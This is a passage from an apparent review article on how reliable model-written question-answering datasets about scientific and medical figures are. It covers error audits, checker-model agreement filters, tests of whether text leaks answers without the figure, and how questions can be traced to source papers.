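Chen and colleagues warn that these counts are not exhaustive, because of how they found the errors. Either two or five reviewers scored each trace from 1 to 5 on each of the three aspects. A single reviewer then rechecked only the traces with a mean score of 2 or lower, even though a 2 means a substantial error. If one reviewer scored a final answer 2 and the other scored it 3, the mean was 2.5 and nobody rechecked it. Such splits were probably common, since Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.40 for the final answers and 0.33 for the reasoning. There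 were therefore probably more than 8 wrong final answers.

The traces are training data, so their errors affect what a model learns but don't directly affect how it is scored. Chen and colleagues built their evaluation set separately, with the same pipeline. Three medical reviewers screened all 300 candidates and removed the 2 in which any of them found a problem.

The contrast with the traces is odd, since their final answers originally came from this pipeline. GPT-5.5 may have added mistakes while revising them. All the traces also involve questions that combine several panels, whereas most of the 300 candidates were of easier or different kinds. The reviewers who screened the candidates may also have been more lenient. The two results don't show which explanation is right, but they are a reason not to treat 2 in 300 as the pipeline's error rate.

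### Have error rates fallen?

*Multimodal QUD* (Wu, Rudman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits. It had GPT-4o write questions and answers about figures in 56 papers on language processing, machine learning and astronomy. The model received the figure and caption, the paper's title and abstract, and the paragraphs that cite the figure. Seventeen researchers then judged 708 of the questions. They were the best-placed judges in any of these audits, because each worked on papers they had written.

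The judges found 106 of the answers (15.0%) unacceptable, even after an automatic filter had discarded answers that did not come from the citing paragraphs. Two co-authors of one paper independently judged 39 of the answers and disagreed about only one. Their agreement makes the 15% figure more credible, but a single pair can't show how much other judges would differ.

The researchers also judged that 8.8% of the questions did not need the figure, and that 45.1% could not be answered from the figure and caption alone. Wu and colleagues wanted questions of the second kind because they were studying questions that a figure raises and the text answers, but the same questions would be defective in a test of figure reading. Judgements about whether the figure and caption were enough seem much less stable than those about correctness. The same two co-authors, working independently, agreed on only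 67.5% of 40 questions, and reached 95% agreement after discussing their standards.

| Audit | Who wrote the answers | What the model received | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivQA, by Li, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4V | The figure | 19 of 100 items at odds with the figure |
| Figure questions, by Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Figure, caption, title, abstract and citing paragraphs | 106 of 708 answers unacceptable |
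| Medical traces, by Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Images, any extra context, list of relevant panels and a draft answer | At least 8 of 100 final answers wrong |

Error rates fall as the models get newer, but the newer models also had more help. GPT-4V had to get everything from the image, while GPT-4o could take its answer from the authors' text and GPT-5.5 started with an answer. The judges and their standards also differed. Measuring the improvement properly would require running ArXivQA's prompt on the same figures with a current model and having the same people judge both sets of questions, which none of these audits did.

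Error rates have still probably fallen, because newer models read figures better. On the 2,650 questions in CrossPanel, a late-2024 version of GPT-4o scored 45.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that is not among the strongest of 2026, scored 73.4%. Among correct answers, 24.8% of GPT-4o's and 8.4% of Gemini's had a factual error in the explanation. It is uncertain how far this improvement carries over to writing questions, because a model that writes a question also chooses what to ask about.

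Recent papers do not always use recent models to write their questions, however. Two 2026 papers, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Oamen and colleagues, used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Oamen and colleagues had it draft 1,000 questions with answers from figure descriptions that trained annotators had written. People then spent about 200 hours correcting the drafts, or about twelve minutes per question.

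## Can a second model catch the wrong answers?

Human correction takes twelve minutes per question, which is too slow for a set of many thousands, so some pipelines have a second model check the answers instead. These agreement filters remove some wrong labels but miss many, and they also discard sound items, especially hard ones.

### Agreeing with a visible answer

In LiveXiv, GPT-4o writes the questions and Claude Sonnet, a model from another company, checks them. Claude receives the figure, the question and GPT-4o's answer, and the pipeline drops the item if Claude disagrees. In a preliminary manual check on part of the set, Shabtay and colleagues found that this step reduced the proportion of incorrect items by 38.5% and removed 6.15% of the valid ones. They do not report the sample size or the error rate before filtering.

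The 38.5% may be the share of wrong items that the filter removed, which would match how they report the loss of valid items. Or it may be the fall in the proportion of wrong items in the set, which fits their wording better, though not conclusively.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 items are wrong. On the first reading, the filter removes 77 wrong items and about 49 valid ones, leaving 123 wrong and 751 valid:

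123 / (123 + 751) = 14.1%

On the second reading, the error rate falls from 20% to 12.3%. Assuming the same loss of valid items, the filter removed about 95 of the 200 wrong ones. On either reading, more than half of the wrong items remain in the set.

The result depends on what share of the answers in the original set were wrong. This table applies the same rates to three starting shares, although in practice the rates would probably differ between them.

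| Wrong before filtering | Wrong after, first reading | Wrong after, second reading | Valid items among those removed, first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 75% |
| 20% | 14.1% | 12.3% | 39% |
| 40% | 30.4% | 24.6% | 19% |

In a fairly clean set, nearly all the items are valid, so even with a loss of only 6.15%, most of the items the filter removes are valid. The filter makes more sense for a set with many invalid items.

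Claude's own score also suggests that the check was lenient. As a checker, Claude Sonnet had accepted the labelled answers to all 7,328 figure questions. When it took the finished test in 2024, it chose the labelled answer for 75.4% of them and a different option for the other 1,800 or so. Part of the gap may come from the test format, which required a letter straight away. Still, agreeing with an answer that is shown seems much easier than reaching the same answer independently.

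Shabtay and colleagues also had people verify 1,000 of the filtered items, half on figures and half on tables, and ran all 17 models on this subset. On average, a model's scores on the subset and the full set differed by 2.3 percentage points for figures and 2.1 for tables. They conclude that the pipeline is quite robust, but this comparison doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

### When two models make the same mistake

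A second model is most useful if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the earlier example of 1,000 four-option items, 200 are mislabelled. Suppose a checker answers each question without seeing the label, reads 80% of the figures correctly, and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. It will reproduce 640 of the 800 correct labels, but only about 13 of the 200 wrong ones, because it must make the same mistake as the first model to match a wrong label. Keeping only the items where the checker's answer matches the label gives a set with an error rate of 2%.

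Now suppose the checker repeats the writer's mistake half the time, because whatever misled one model also misleads the other. It passes 100 of the wrong labels, and the error rate after filtering is 13.5%. The checker is as accurate as before on the correctly labelled items, and only the overlap in errors has changed.

Li, Chen and colleagues argue that such overlap is likely when both models look at the same figure. If the two curves in the yeast plot have similar colours, or a bad crop has cut off half the legend, any model may confuse the mutant with the wild type. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public material and may fill gaps with the same guesses. But Li, Chen and colleagues did not measure how often two models misread a figure in the same way. LiveXiv's numbers don't show this either, since Claude may have passed wrong answers because it shared GPT-4o's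 misreading or because it agreed too readily.

### Writing from the text and checking against the figure

VeriSciQA tries to keep its writer and checker from making the same errors. The writer gets the paper's text without the figure, and the checker gets the figure without the paragraph the answer came from.

The yeast paper has the sentence "At 37 °C the mutant reached less than half the density of the wild type (Fig. 3a)." DeepSeek-v3, used here as a text-only model, first restates this as a claim about what the figure shows. It then turns the claim into a question, such as how the mutant's density compared with the wild type's, and takes the answer, "less than half", from the claim. It can reject claims that are too vague, and it rejected one that stated only that a figure shows "the workflow of self-supervision". GPT-4o is given the figure and adds the wrong options, but it does not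 determine which answer counts as correct.

In the first check, DeepSeek-v3 receives only text (the citing paragraph, the question and the options) and must pick only the labelled answer. This catches mistakes made while writing the question. In one rejected item, the paper stated that a smaller competition rate gives a smaller critical mobility, but the labelled answer was that it gives a larger one. Another check removes questions that a model can answer from the caption without the figure.

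The last check is the agreement filter. OpenAI's o4-mini receives the figure, the caption, the question and the options, but not the label. It answers three times, with some randomness in its output, and the pipeline keeps the item if at least two answers match the label. If DeepSeek-v3 had changed "less than half" to "more than half" and the text check had missed it, the pipeline would keep the item only if o4-mini misread the plot in the same direction.

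Repetition reduces lucky matches but does not eliminate them. A model that guesses at random among four options matches the label once in four tries. It matches in at least two of three tries with probability

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

So some questions that the figure cannot answer will probably get through.

The checker can also miss faults that do not stop it from finding the intended answer. One published item asks at what magnitude the number of stars in a region starts to fall, with the options "greater than 12", "greater than 14", "greater than 16" and "greater than 18". The answer marked correct is "greater than 16", but any magnitude greater than 16 is also greater than 12 and 14, so three of the four options are true. A sensible model picks the narrowest of the three, which matches the marked answer, so the item passes.

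Very little passes all these steps. Li, Chen and colleagues also checked small random samples of what the pipeline rejected at each stage to see how much of it was sound.

| Stage | Left after this stage | Share of the previous stage | Sound material among sampled rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 680,877 | | |
| Questions written | 261,116 | 38.4% | 7 of 30 claims |
| Text checks | 55,372 | 21.2% | 14 of 50 (against the paragraph), 17 of 50 (caption only) |
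| Figure check | 20,272 | 36.6% | 9 of 50 |

The figure check rejected 35,100 items. If 18% of them were good, as in the sample, it discarded about 6,300 good items and 28,800 bad ones. Even if every item it kept was good, it lost nearly a quarter of the good items it checked, compared with the 6.15% reported for LiveXiv. This estimate is rough because the sample included only 50 rejected items. The loss matters less for VeriSciQA than it would for a small set, because more papers are readily available to process.

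### Did the filtering work?

The students who rated ArXivQA and SPIQA also rated 200 items from VeriSciQA in the same way. These are the average scores out of 5:

| Aspect | VeriSciQA | SPIQA | ArXivQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 4.49 | 4.19 | 3.96 |
| Fit with the figure's purpose | 4.35 | 4.34 | 4.06 |
| Need for the figure | 4.40 | 4.35 | 4.17 |
| Answerable without the rest of the paper | 4.34 | 4.52 | 4.18 |

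VeriSciQA is clearly ahead of SPIQA on factual correctness, which the figure check is meant to improve. It is level with SPIQA on the next two aspects and behind on the last. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to questions that rely on a detail in the citing paragraph that is in neither the figure nor the caption.

At most 13% of VeriSciQA's ratings for factual correctness could have been a 1, by the same calculation that gave a ceiling of 26% for ArXivQA. The raters saw the labelled answer while judging, which may have led them to rate all three sets generously.

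The second test of the filtering is an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Li, Chen and colleagues trained the same small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately on 20,272 items from different stages of the pipeline. After training on unfiltered items, the model's average score on outside tests of figures and science was 0.37 points lower than before. It was 0.24 points higher after training on items that had passed the text checks, and 2.05 points higher after training on fully checked items. The number of training items was the same each time, so the difference comes from which items were used.

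This supports the figure check, but the gains are small and some of the tests are short. Two of the four scores in the average come from tests with 250 and 122 questions, where the gains amount to five more correct answers on one test and one more on the other. A dataset's usefulness for training is also only loosely related to whether its labels are correct. Training on ArXivQA improved scores on simple descriptive questions about charts by 5.42 points, compared with 3.28 for VeriSciQA, even though the audit found faults in ArXivQA.

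### The hard items go first

A checking model rejects items with wrong labels, but it also rejects correctly labelled items that are too hard for it. Of the 50 sampled rejects from VeriSciQA's figure check, nine were sound items that were too hard for the checker. Shabtay and colleagues warn that each additional checker may remove more difficult questions, and they used only a checker about as capable as the model that wrote the questions.

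If o4-mini must reproduce every label, the evaluation set cannot contain a question that o4-mini reliably gets wrong, even if an expert finds the figure clear. Stronger models could then get top scores without being able to read the hardest figures.

The filter may also favour the model that does the checking. Claude led the next-best model by about 9 points on LiveXiv's figure questions and 21 on its table questions, and Shabtay and colleagues caution that Claude's role as checker may have tilted the set towards questions it could answer. Claude also came first on three older tests of charts, documents and diagrams that it had not checked, but by only 0.5 to 5 points. The best scores on those tests were already high, which left little room for a bigger lead, so the comparison is at most weak evidence that checking gave Claude an advantage.

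Shabtay and colleagues then swapped the roles on the same papers, so that Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o checked them. Claude stayed first, but GPT-4o fell four places on the figure questions, which they attribute to losing the advantage of having written them. Checking the questions therefore seems to have helped GPT-4o's ranking less than writing them did. The swap is weak evidence about Claude, which had a role in both versions. In a later version, three models took turns in the roles and the ranking stayed similar, which is better evidence that the bias is small. However, scores on a manually checked subset differed more from those on the full set in that version. Shabtay and colleagues attribute this to the third model, Qwen2-VL-72B, which was weaker and probably added noise.

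Li, Chen and colleagues point out that o4-mini, the checker for VeriSciQA, did not get the top score. Gemini 3 Flash beat it, scoring 80.5% on 2,000 random items from the finished set. So the filtering did not produce a set on which only the checker does well, but it could still have given o4-mini a smaller advantage, since Gemini might have led by more on an unfiltered set. o4-mini also missed at least 19.5% of the sample, even though it had answered every item correctly in at least two of three tries during filtering, so some of its earlier correct answers were probably luck.

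### A measurement from grammar tests

The most careful measurement of these effects comes from a November 2026 study of language rather than figures. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect. Each pair's label records which sentence is meant to be acceptable, and a model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Many people have judged each pair, and their judgments provide an independent standard for the labels.

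Tang and Qu took 348 English pairs, each with about 20 human judgements, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, each with 12. They treated a label as unsupported if half or fewer of the judges chose the intended sentence. Three current models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, then checked every pair.

When the models chose the better of two English sentences, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the unsupported labels, while one person found 47%. A checker that accepts almost every label will look accurate here, because about 95% of the labels were fine. The English set has only 19 unsupported labels, so these detection rates are imprecise. The French set has 112, of which the models found 38% to 46% and one person found 50%.

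Tang and Qu also showed the models the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it, much as LiveXiv does. In English, the models then caught more of the unsupported labels, 28% to 40%, but raised more false alarms. So showing a checker the label does not always make it more lenient.

To measure the effect on scores, they fixed one filter in advance. Gemini rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the filter flagged a pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. They then tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on flagged pairs than on the others. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but hardly changed the order of the models. Deleting the same number of pairs at random left average accuracy unchanged. In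 the French set, people supported the label of 341 of the 426 flagged pairs, so four in five deletions removed a good pair.

Some of this is due to ordinary difficulty, since people also disagree more about hard pairs. The models' accuracy was 13.7 points lower on pairs that one human judge would have flagged, and 21.7 points lower on pairs that a panel of three would have flagged. The gap for Gemini's ratings was significantly larger than the gap for one judge but about the same as for three. So there is some evidence that models share errors beyond what difficulty explains, but it is not overwhelming. Tang and Qu repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs, with every choice fixed beforehand. They again found a gap, this time of 13.4 points, and a smaller rise in scores, which was 1.6 points more than random deletion produced.

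Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models prefer the same sentences because they learned from similar text, although their data do not test this explanation. Figures may behave differently, because the height of a bar can be measured, while whether a sentence sounds natural is a matter of speakers' judgement. In both cases, though, if the checker and the tested models tend to fail on the same items, deleting the items the checker rejects will raise the models' scores.

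They recommend sending flagged items to people instead of deleting them. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, on the first reading of LiveXiv's figures, reviewers would check 126 flagged items, find 77 wrong labels and keep the 49 sound items. The other 123 wrong labels would remain among the items the checker had approved.

### Checks that need no model

An ordinary program can find some faults. In *ResearchQA*, Imran and Solanky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 6,211 questions about 494 papers, with passages quoted from each paper as evidence. Their program checks whether each quoted passage occurs in the paper. It first evens out differences caused by PDF text extraction, such as hyphens at line breaks, joined letters and curly quotation marks, then looks for an exact match. They decided against measuring similarity of meaning because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass.

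Such a check gives the same result every time and cannot share a model's misreading. Imran and Solanky used it mainly to grade the answers of eight models on a sample of 100 questions. Depending on the model, it matched 70.0% to 84.5% of the quotations to the paper. They had also asked a model to rate how well the answers were grounded in the source, without giving it the paper. That model could only judge whether an answer sounded right, and it gave every system a perfect 5.

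In a figure pipeline, a test like this could confirm that the sentence behind a claim is in the paper, but not that it supports the answer. Suppose a model writes that the yeast mutant levels off after 28 hours and cites the sentence about less than half the density. The item passes because the quotation is genuine, even though the sentence doesn't mention when growth stopped. The test also can't check whether the authors described their own plot correctly. ResearchQA avoids this last problem only because none of its questions require a figure. Imran and Solanky acknowledge that no experts have independently validated even a sample of its answers.

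## Can the question be answered without the figure?

An item with a correct label doesn't test figure reading if the text already reveals the answer. Agreement filters don't detect this problem, because a checker can agree with the label by using general knowledge instead of reading the plot.

### How text gives the answer away

Some questions need only general knowledge, like the ArXivQA question about what "exponential moving average" refers to. A less obvious case would be a question that asks whether wild-type or mutant yeast grows better at 37 °C. Biologists probably report mutants that grow poorly more often than mutants that outgrow the wild type, so "wild type" is a good guess without the plot.

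The wording and the wrong options can also reveal the right answer. In the ArXivQA item, the wrong options include forecasting stock prices and averaging chemical mixtures, which a reader can probably dismiss without knowing the term. Wrong options that are too similar to the right answer can reveal it too. Suppose the correct answer is "the mutant, after 20 hours", and a model writes the wrong options by changing one detail at a time: "the wild type, after 20 hours", "the mutant, after 12 hours" and "the mutant, after 30 hours". A reader can then find the correct answer without the figure by choosing the most common strain and the most common time.

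One question can also give away the answer to another about the same figure. For example, "Why does the mutant reach less than half the wild type's density?" answers any item that compares the two densities. In sets of true and edited claims, an edit can produce a sentence that authors would be unlikely to write. One edit in M2-Verify swaps "significant edema" and "minimal edema", and a model might guess that few authors publish a scan to show minimal swelling.

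Finally, the caption may state the finding. A model could then answer from the caption in any set that shows it along with the figure, as VeriSciQA does. The yeast caption describes only the strains and conditions, but many authors would write "The mutant reaches less than half the density of the wild type". Ansari and colleagues note that medical captions are often highly descriptive.

### The no-image test

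In the no-image test, researchers give a model the item without its figure and count the correct answers. They can vary what they remove or change, and each version detects something different.

| What the model receives | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| Options only | Whether the wrong options single out the right one |
| Question and options | Whether knowledge, wording or options give the answer away |
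| Question, options and caption | Whether the caption adds to this |
| Question, options and a blank image | The same as without an image, but with the usual input format |
| Figure with one label blurred | Whether the model answers without a detail it needs |
| Figure with a false caption | Whether the model follows the caption or the image |

The prompt should ask for a best guess. Some models decline to answer when the figure is missing, and counting a refusal as a wrong answer hides what the model could have inferred.

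The score is meaningful only when compared with chance, which is 25% for four equally likely options, 50% for a balanced yes-or-no question and close to zero for most open questions. If some answers are correct more often than others, the score should instead be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer.

Suppose a model scores 45% without the images on a set with four options per question. A simple guessing model assumes that it solves a share s of the items from the text and picks at random on the rest:

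0.45 = s + 0.25 × (1 − s)

s = (0.45 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 26.7%

In a set of 1,000 items, the model would solve about 267 from the text and guess another 183 correctly. The estimate of s is less certain in smaller sets. Its 95% interval runs from about 23% to 31% with 1,000 items, but from 14% to 40% with 100.

This correction changes how to interpret a score obtained with the figures. If the same model scores 70% with them, 267 of its 700 correct answers needed no figure. It got 433 of the other 733 items right, or 59%, and some of those were lucky guesses. After the same allowance for guessing, it could read the figure for only about 45% of the items that required it.

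The guessing model assumes that text either gives an answer away completely or not at all. Text can also just rule out some options. If it let the model eliminate two of the four options on 80% of the items and none on the rest, the score would again be 45%:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45

No item in this set can be fully solved from the text alone, but in four out of five, the text gives away something about the answer. The 27% is therefore best read as a measure of how much the text helps, not as the share of bad items.

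### Removing the items that fail

Shabtay and colleagues used the test to filter questions for LiveXiv. Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model, answered each question several times without the image or any description of it. The pipeline removed the questions the model consistently got right, about 30% of the total.

Repetition matters because a model can guess correctly by chance. In the example above, a filter that removed every item the model answered correctly once would discard the 267 solvable items and 183 sound ones. If the filter required three correct answers in three attempts, and the guesses were random each time, it would discard only about 11 sound items. Repetition does not help if the model always prefers the longest option, because it will make the same lucky guess each time.

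For VeriSciQA, Li, Chen and colleagues also gave the models the caption. DeepSeek-v3 tried each question first because it was cheaper, and o4-mini then tried the ones DeepSeek-v3 got wrong. The pipeline kept a question only if both models failed. Li, Chen and colleagues describe repeated attempts only for the later check against the figure. If each model made one random guess on a question that needed the figure, the question would have a 56% chance (0.75 × 0.75) of being kept. Lucky guesses may explain why this check rejected many of the 17 questions that were found to be sound in a sample of 50 rejects.

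The caption-only filter in M2-Verify did not check the false claims because the pipeline wrote them after filtering. Suppose a claim about yeast at 37 °C passes the filter, and the pipeline then changes the temperature to 30 °C. If the caption gives the temperature as 37 °C, it contradicts the edited version, so the plot isn't needed to reject the claim.

An experiment by Ansari and colleagues suggests that a model could still judge many claims from the text alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged 71.3% of the medical claims correctly with the images and 71.0% with only the claim and caption. To allow for an uneven mix of labels, they also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "refuted". Guessing without regard to the claim has an expected macro-F1 of at most about 50, whatever the mix. Qwen scored 70.4 with the images and 68.1 without them.

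The images did help GPT-4o-mini, whose macro-F1 on the same claims rose from 56.4 to 73.0 when it had them. Qwen may have been poor at reading scans and so relied on the text in both conditions. On the claims from outside medicine, Qwen's macro-F1 rose from 52.2 to 68.1 with the figures, so the text seems to have revealed much less about the answers there.

### Results from 2026

People cannot reliably judge whether a model needs the image to answer a question. For *DISSECT*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) collected 12,000 chemistry and biology questions from Indian school materials and checked by hand that a person would need the image for each one. They then tested 18 models with and without the images.

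| Model | Chemistry, with image | Chemistry, text only | Biology, with image | Biology, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 24.3% | 78.3% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 23.6% | 77.1% | 50.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 62.4% | 21.1% | 70.6% | 46.8% |
| InternVL3-1B | 33.6% | 15.3% | 41.2% | 30.6% |

GPT-5 answered half of the biology questions without seeing the figures. One question asks which chamber of the heart receives deoxygenated blood from the body, which is textbook knowledge. The text of a chemistry question that asks for the name of the compound in a drawing gives a model much less information.

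The set mixes multiple-choice and numerical questions, so there is no single chance level. If every biology question had four options, then under the guessing model GPT-5 would have solved 35% of them from text. Numerical questions are harder to guess, so including them would raise that share. Neither number applies directly to scientific papers, because a new finding is less likely than the anatomy of the heart to be general knowledge.

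Careful design can remove most of this leakage. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) has 9,000 test questions built from 1,000 CT and MRI images that experts had already labelled. The questions come from templates, so their wording contains almost nothing about the particular scan. In multiple-choice questions about disease, the wrong options are plausible diseases of the same part of the body, so knowing that the scan shows a knee doesn't help.

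Several models answered questions from the new set and three older medical sets without the images. On open questions, they scored between 11.5% and 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, but only 2% to 10% on the new set. On multiple-choice questions, they did noticeably better than chance on the medical part of MMMU, a set of college-level questions, but scored about 25% on the new set.

Even 25% may be slightly too low a baseline here, because every multiple-choice question about disease includes the option "no pathology seen". Medical models often chose this option when they had no scan. It is the right answer for normal scans, which make up 28.1% of the images. If the disease questions have the same mix, always choosing it would score about 28%.

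Open-ended questions are harder to guess, so models tend to score lower on them without the figure. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, took 540 images from existing test sets and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It wrote three with help from the original question and the fourth from the image alone, to keep clues out of the wording. Six open models scored 1% to 9% without the images.

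The models also did worse on the new questions than on the original ones when they had the images. Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on those written from the image alone. Singla and colleagues interpret such drops as a sign that models rely on text, but most of this one probably comes from harder questions. Without the images, the six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, answered only 5% to 9% of the original questions correctly, so text alone can explain only a small part of the 27-point drop.

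Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers to questions written from the image alone, compared with 11.7% to 21.9% for the three other versions. The source text can leak an answer, but it also helps the model get the answer right.

In the blurred-label test by Oamen and colleagues, only 5% to 14% of the answers that models invented were right when nothing else in the figure revealed the label. When the figure offered other clues, such as the regular spacing of numbers on an axis, 14% to 66% were right. The models inferred those correct answers from the rest of the figure, so these answers are not text leakage. Blurring a label therefore cannot replace testing models with no image.

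Another test measured how far models trust captions. Two or three false claims were inserted into the captions of 100 figures, and models were asked to describe the figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 followed the image rather than the caption on 89% of the false claims. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, did so on only 5%. If a caption states the finding, a model like Phi-4 Multimodal can answer the question correctly by repeating the caption.

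### Measuring leakage from the text alone

Researchers can also measure leakage before training or testing a vision-language model. Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, studied models that use a medical image and a short caption to outline a lesion, such as a colon polyp. In the colonoscopy and breast ultrasound sets, a program had chosen the size word in each caption by measuring the reference outline, which is also used to score the model. It wrote "small" if the lesion covered less than 8% of the image and "large" if it covered at least 30%.

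Their leakage score comes from a simple regression that predicts the logarithm of the lesion's area, z, from the words and word pairs in the caption. They fit it on four fifths of a set and test it on the remaining fifth, rotating until every caption has a prediction ẑ. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of z. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the captions are no better than always predicting the average. On six of the seven test sets, the score was between 0.54 and 0.77. Shuffling the captions among the images gave the chance level, which was zero or slightly below.

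The builder of a figure set could do something similar by training a simple classifier to predict labels from the questions, options and captions. The classifier could find patterns peculiar to the set, such as a typical phrasing of edited claims, that a general-purpose model would miss. Such patterns may partly explain why a fact-checking model that Ansari and colleagues trained on M2-Verify judged 74.6% of the medical claims correctly without the images, and 76.3% with them.

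### Why a low score does not certify a set

The seventh set in the study by Nataraj and colleagues, CVC-300, had a leakage score of only 0.24, although its captions are no cleaner than those of the other sets. The size word is "small" in 58 of its 60 captions, which leaves little variation for the regression to use. When they gave a published model only the size word, it kept 85.9% of the improvement that the full captions produced, so the model was using the leaked information despite the low score.

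A score can also miss a leak because the score measures something else. In the breast ultrasound set, 30 of the 65 captions for images with a lesion give the diagnosis, always correctly. A regression that predicts area is not designed to detect this kind of leak.

The no-image test has a similar weakness, because its result depends on the model. On the medical claims in M2-Verify, GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 without the images was nearly 12 points lower than Qwen's, so a builder who tried only GPT-4o-mini would have seen much less leakage. Larger models also tend to answer more questions from text alone. Within the InternVL3 family, the text-only score on the DISSECT biology questions rose from 30.6% for the smallest model to 46.8% for the largest. The best models in that study date from 2025, and their successors can probably answer more. The items that passed LiveXiv's filter in 2024 were those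 that Llama-3.1-70B could not reliably solve from text, which is little evidence that a model from late 2026 would also fail. Builders therefore need to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

A correct answer without the image also doesn't show how the model got it. If a model answers that the yeast mutant levels off after about 20 hours, it may have guessed a middle value, relied on general information about how long yeast usually grows, or recalled the paper from its training data. All three raise the text-only score by the same amount. Better wrong options would make guessing a middle value less effective, but they would not stop a model from recalling a memorised paper or recognising one from a strain name in the question.

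## Can the question be traced back to its source paper?

A strain name in a question can lead a model to the source paper, which usually contains the answer. This is an example of citation leakage, a term with no settled technical meaning. Related terms have different meanings. For example, *SPARK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "source leakage" for phrases such as "the authors", which refer to a paper without identifying it.

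### Clues in the caption and the metadata

Suppose the yeast researchers had written a more detailed caption for panel a:

> Growth of strain YLM-417 from the YeastHeat-12 collection at 37 °C, measured as in Okafor et al. [23]. Dashed line: GrowFit-T prediction, with a plateau at 1.837 × 10⁷ cells/ml.

Suppose also that the pipeline saved the image as "lindqvist2026_v2_fig3a.png". Nearly every detail narrows the search.

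| Clue | How it gives the paper away | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| YLM-417 | The strain may appear in only one paper | "the mutant" |
| YeastHeat-12 | Few papers use this dataset | None |
| GrowFit-T | Authors often put a method's name in the title | "a growth model" |
| Okafor et al. [23] | Search engines can list the papers that cite Okafor | None |
| 1.837 × 10⁷ | An exact number rarely occurs in two papers | "about 1.8 × 10⁷", or none |
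| The file name | It contains an author, a year and a figure number | A random code |

A safer caption would be "Growth of wild-type and mutant yeast at 37 °C. Dashed line: prediction of a growth model." The builder also has to edit the image if its legend contains "YLM-417". Otherwise the name remains in the model's input, and a question about "the mutant" doesn't match the plot's labels.

Rewriting can remove information needed to answer the question. An expert may need the strain's name to interpret the curve, and rounding a number can make two answer options equally good. A language model could rewrite thousands of captions cheaply, but each rewrite could introduce an error.

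File names and identifiers matter only if the testing software passes them to the model or the model can find the released files online. Builders may still want to keep them for traceability, as *ReFigBench* does.

### Recalling the paper or looking it up

A model without tools can use a clue to a question's source paper only if it learned about the paper in training. Search tools let a model use the clue to find a paper it has never seen. Finding the paper this way is called source retrieval.

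*CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) tested both with excerpts from machine learning papers. Each excerpt cites one other paper, and the task is to name it. The researchers left out excerpts that contained an author's name or an acronym from the title, but other details can be just as revealing. One excerpt they give as a suitable example mentions a database of 10,297 conference papers.

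In 2024, researchers gave GPT-4o five tries, without internet access, to name the paper cited in each of 254 excerpts. It succeeded on 124, which the researchers then removed. When they let GPT-4o search for and read papers, it identified the cited paper for 35.3% of the remaining 130 excerpts. If it could also have found the 124 papers it had recalled, it would have succeeded on about two thirds of the original set. People with a two-minute limit found the cited paper for 69.7% of a sample of the 130 harder excerpts, in 38 seconds on average. Current models can probably do considerably better than GPT-4o did.

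Claude 3 Opus, without tools, identified 15% to 19% of the papers that GPT-4o had failed to recall. Removing every item that one model can trace may therefore leave many that another model can trace.

The researchers chose these excerpts because they point to a single paper, and most sentences in papers are less revealing. In a sample of 200 excerpts from four automatically collected sets, they judged 65% to be ambiguous or not tied to any specific evidence. Another 14% included an author's name or a title acronym. Naming a paper is also easier than remembering what one of its figures shows, so these results are more informative about looking up an answer than about recalling it.

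### When finding the source spoils the test

In *CLEAR*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) built a system that answers medical questions by combining a model's own knowledge, a local collection of documents and web search. They checked by hand everything the system retrieved, looking for the test item itself and the document it was based on. They recognised the item by matching the question, the options or the reference answer, and the source document by its title or its identifier in PubMed Central or PubMed, an index of biomedical papers.

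| Evaluation set | Origin of the items | Items | Item retrieved | Source found, with o3-mini | Source found, with Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 500 | 0 | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| MedRBench, diagnosis | Published case reports | 957 | 0 | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| MedRBench, treatment | Published case reports | 496 | 0 | 75.0% | 77.6% |
| MedQA | Licensing-exam-style questions | 1,273 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
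| NEJM-QA | Residency exams | 655 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| HealthBench, hard part | Health conversations | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The system found sources only for the sets made from papers. The choice of model hardly mattered.

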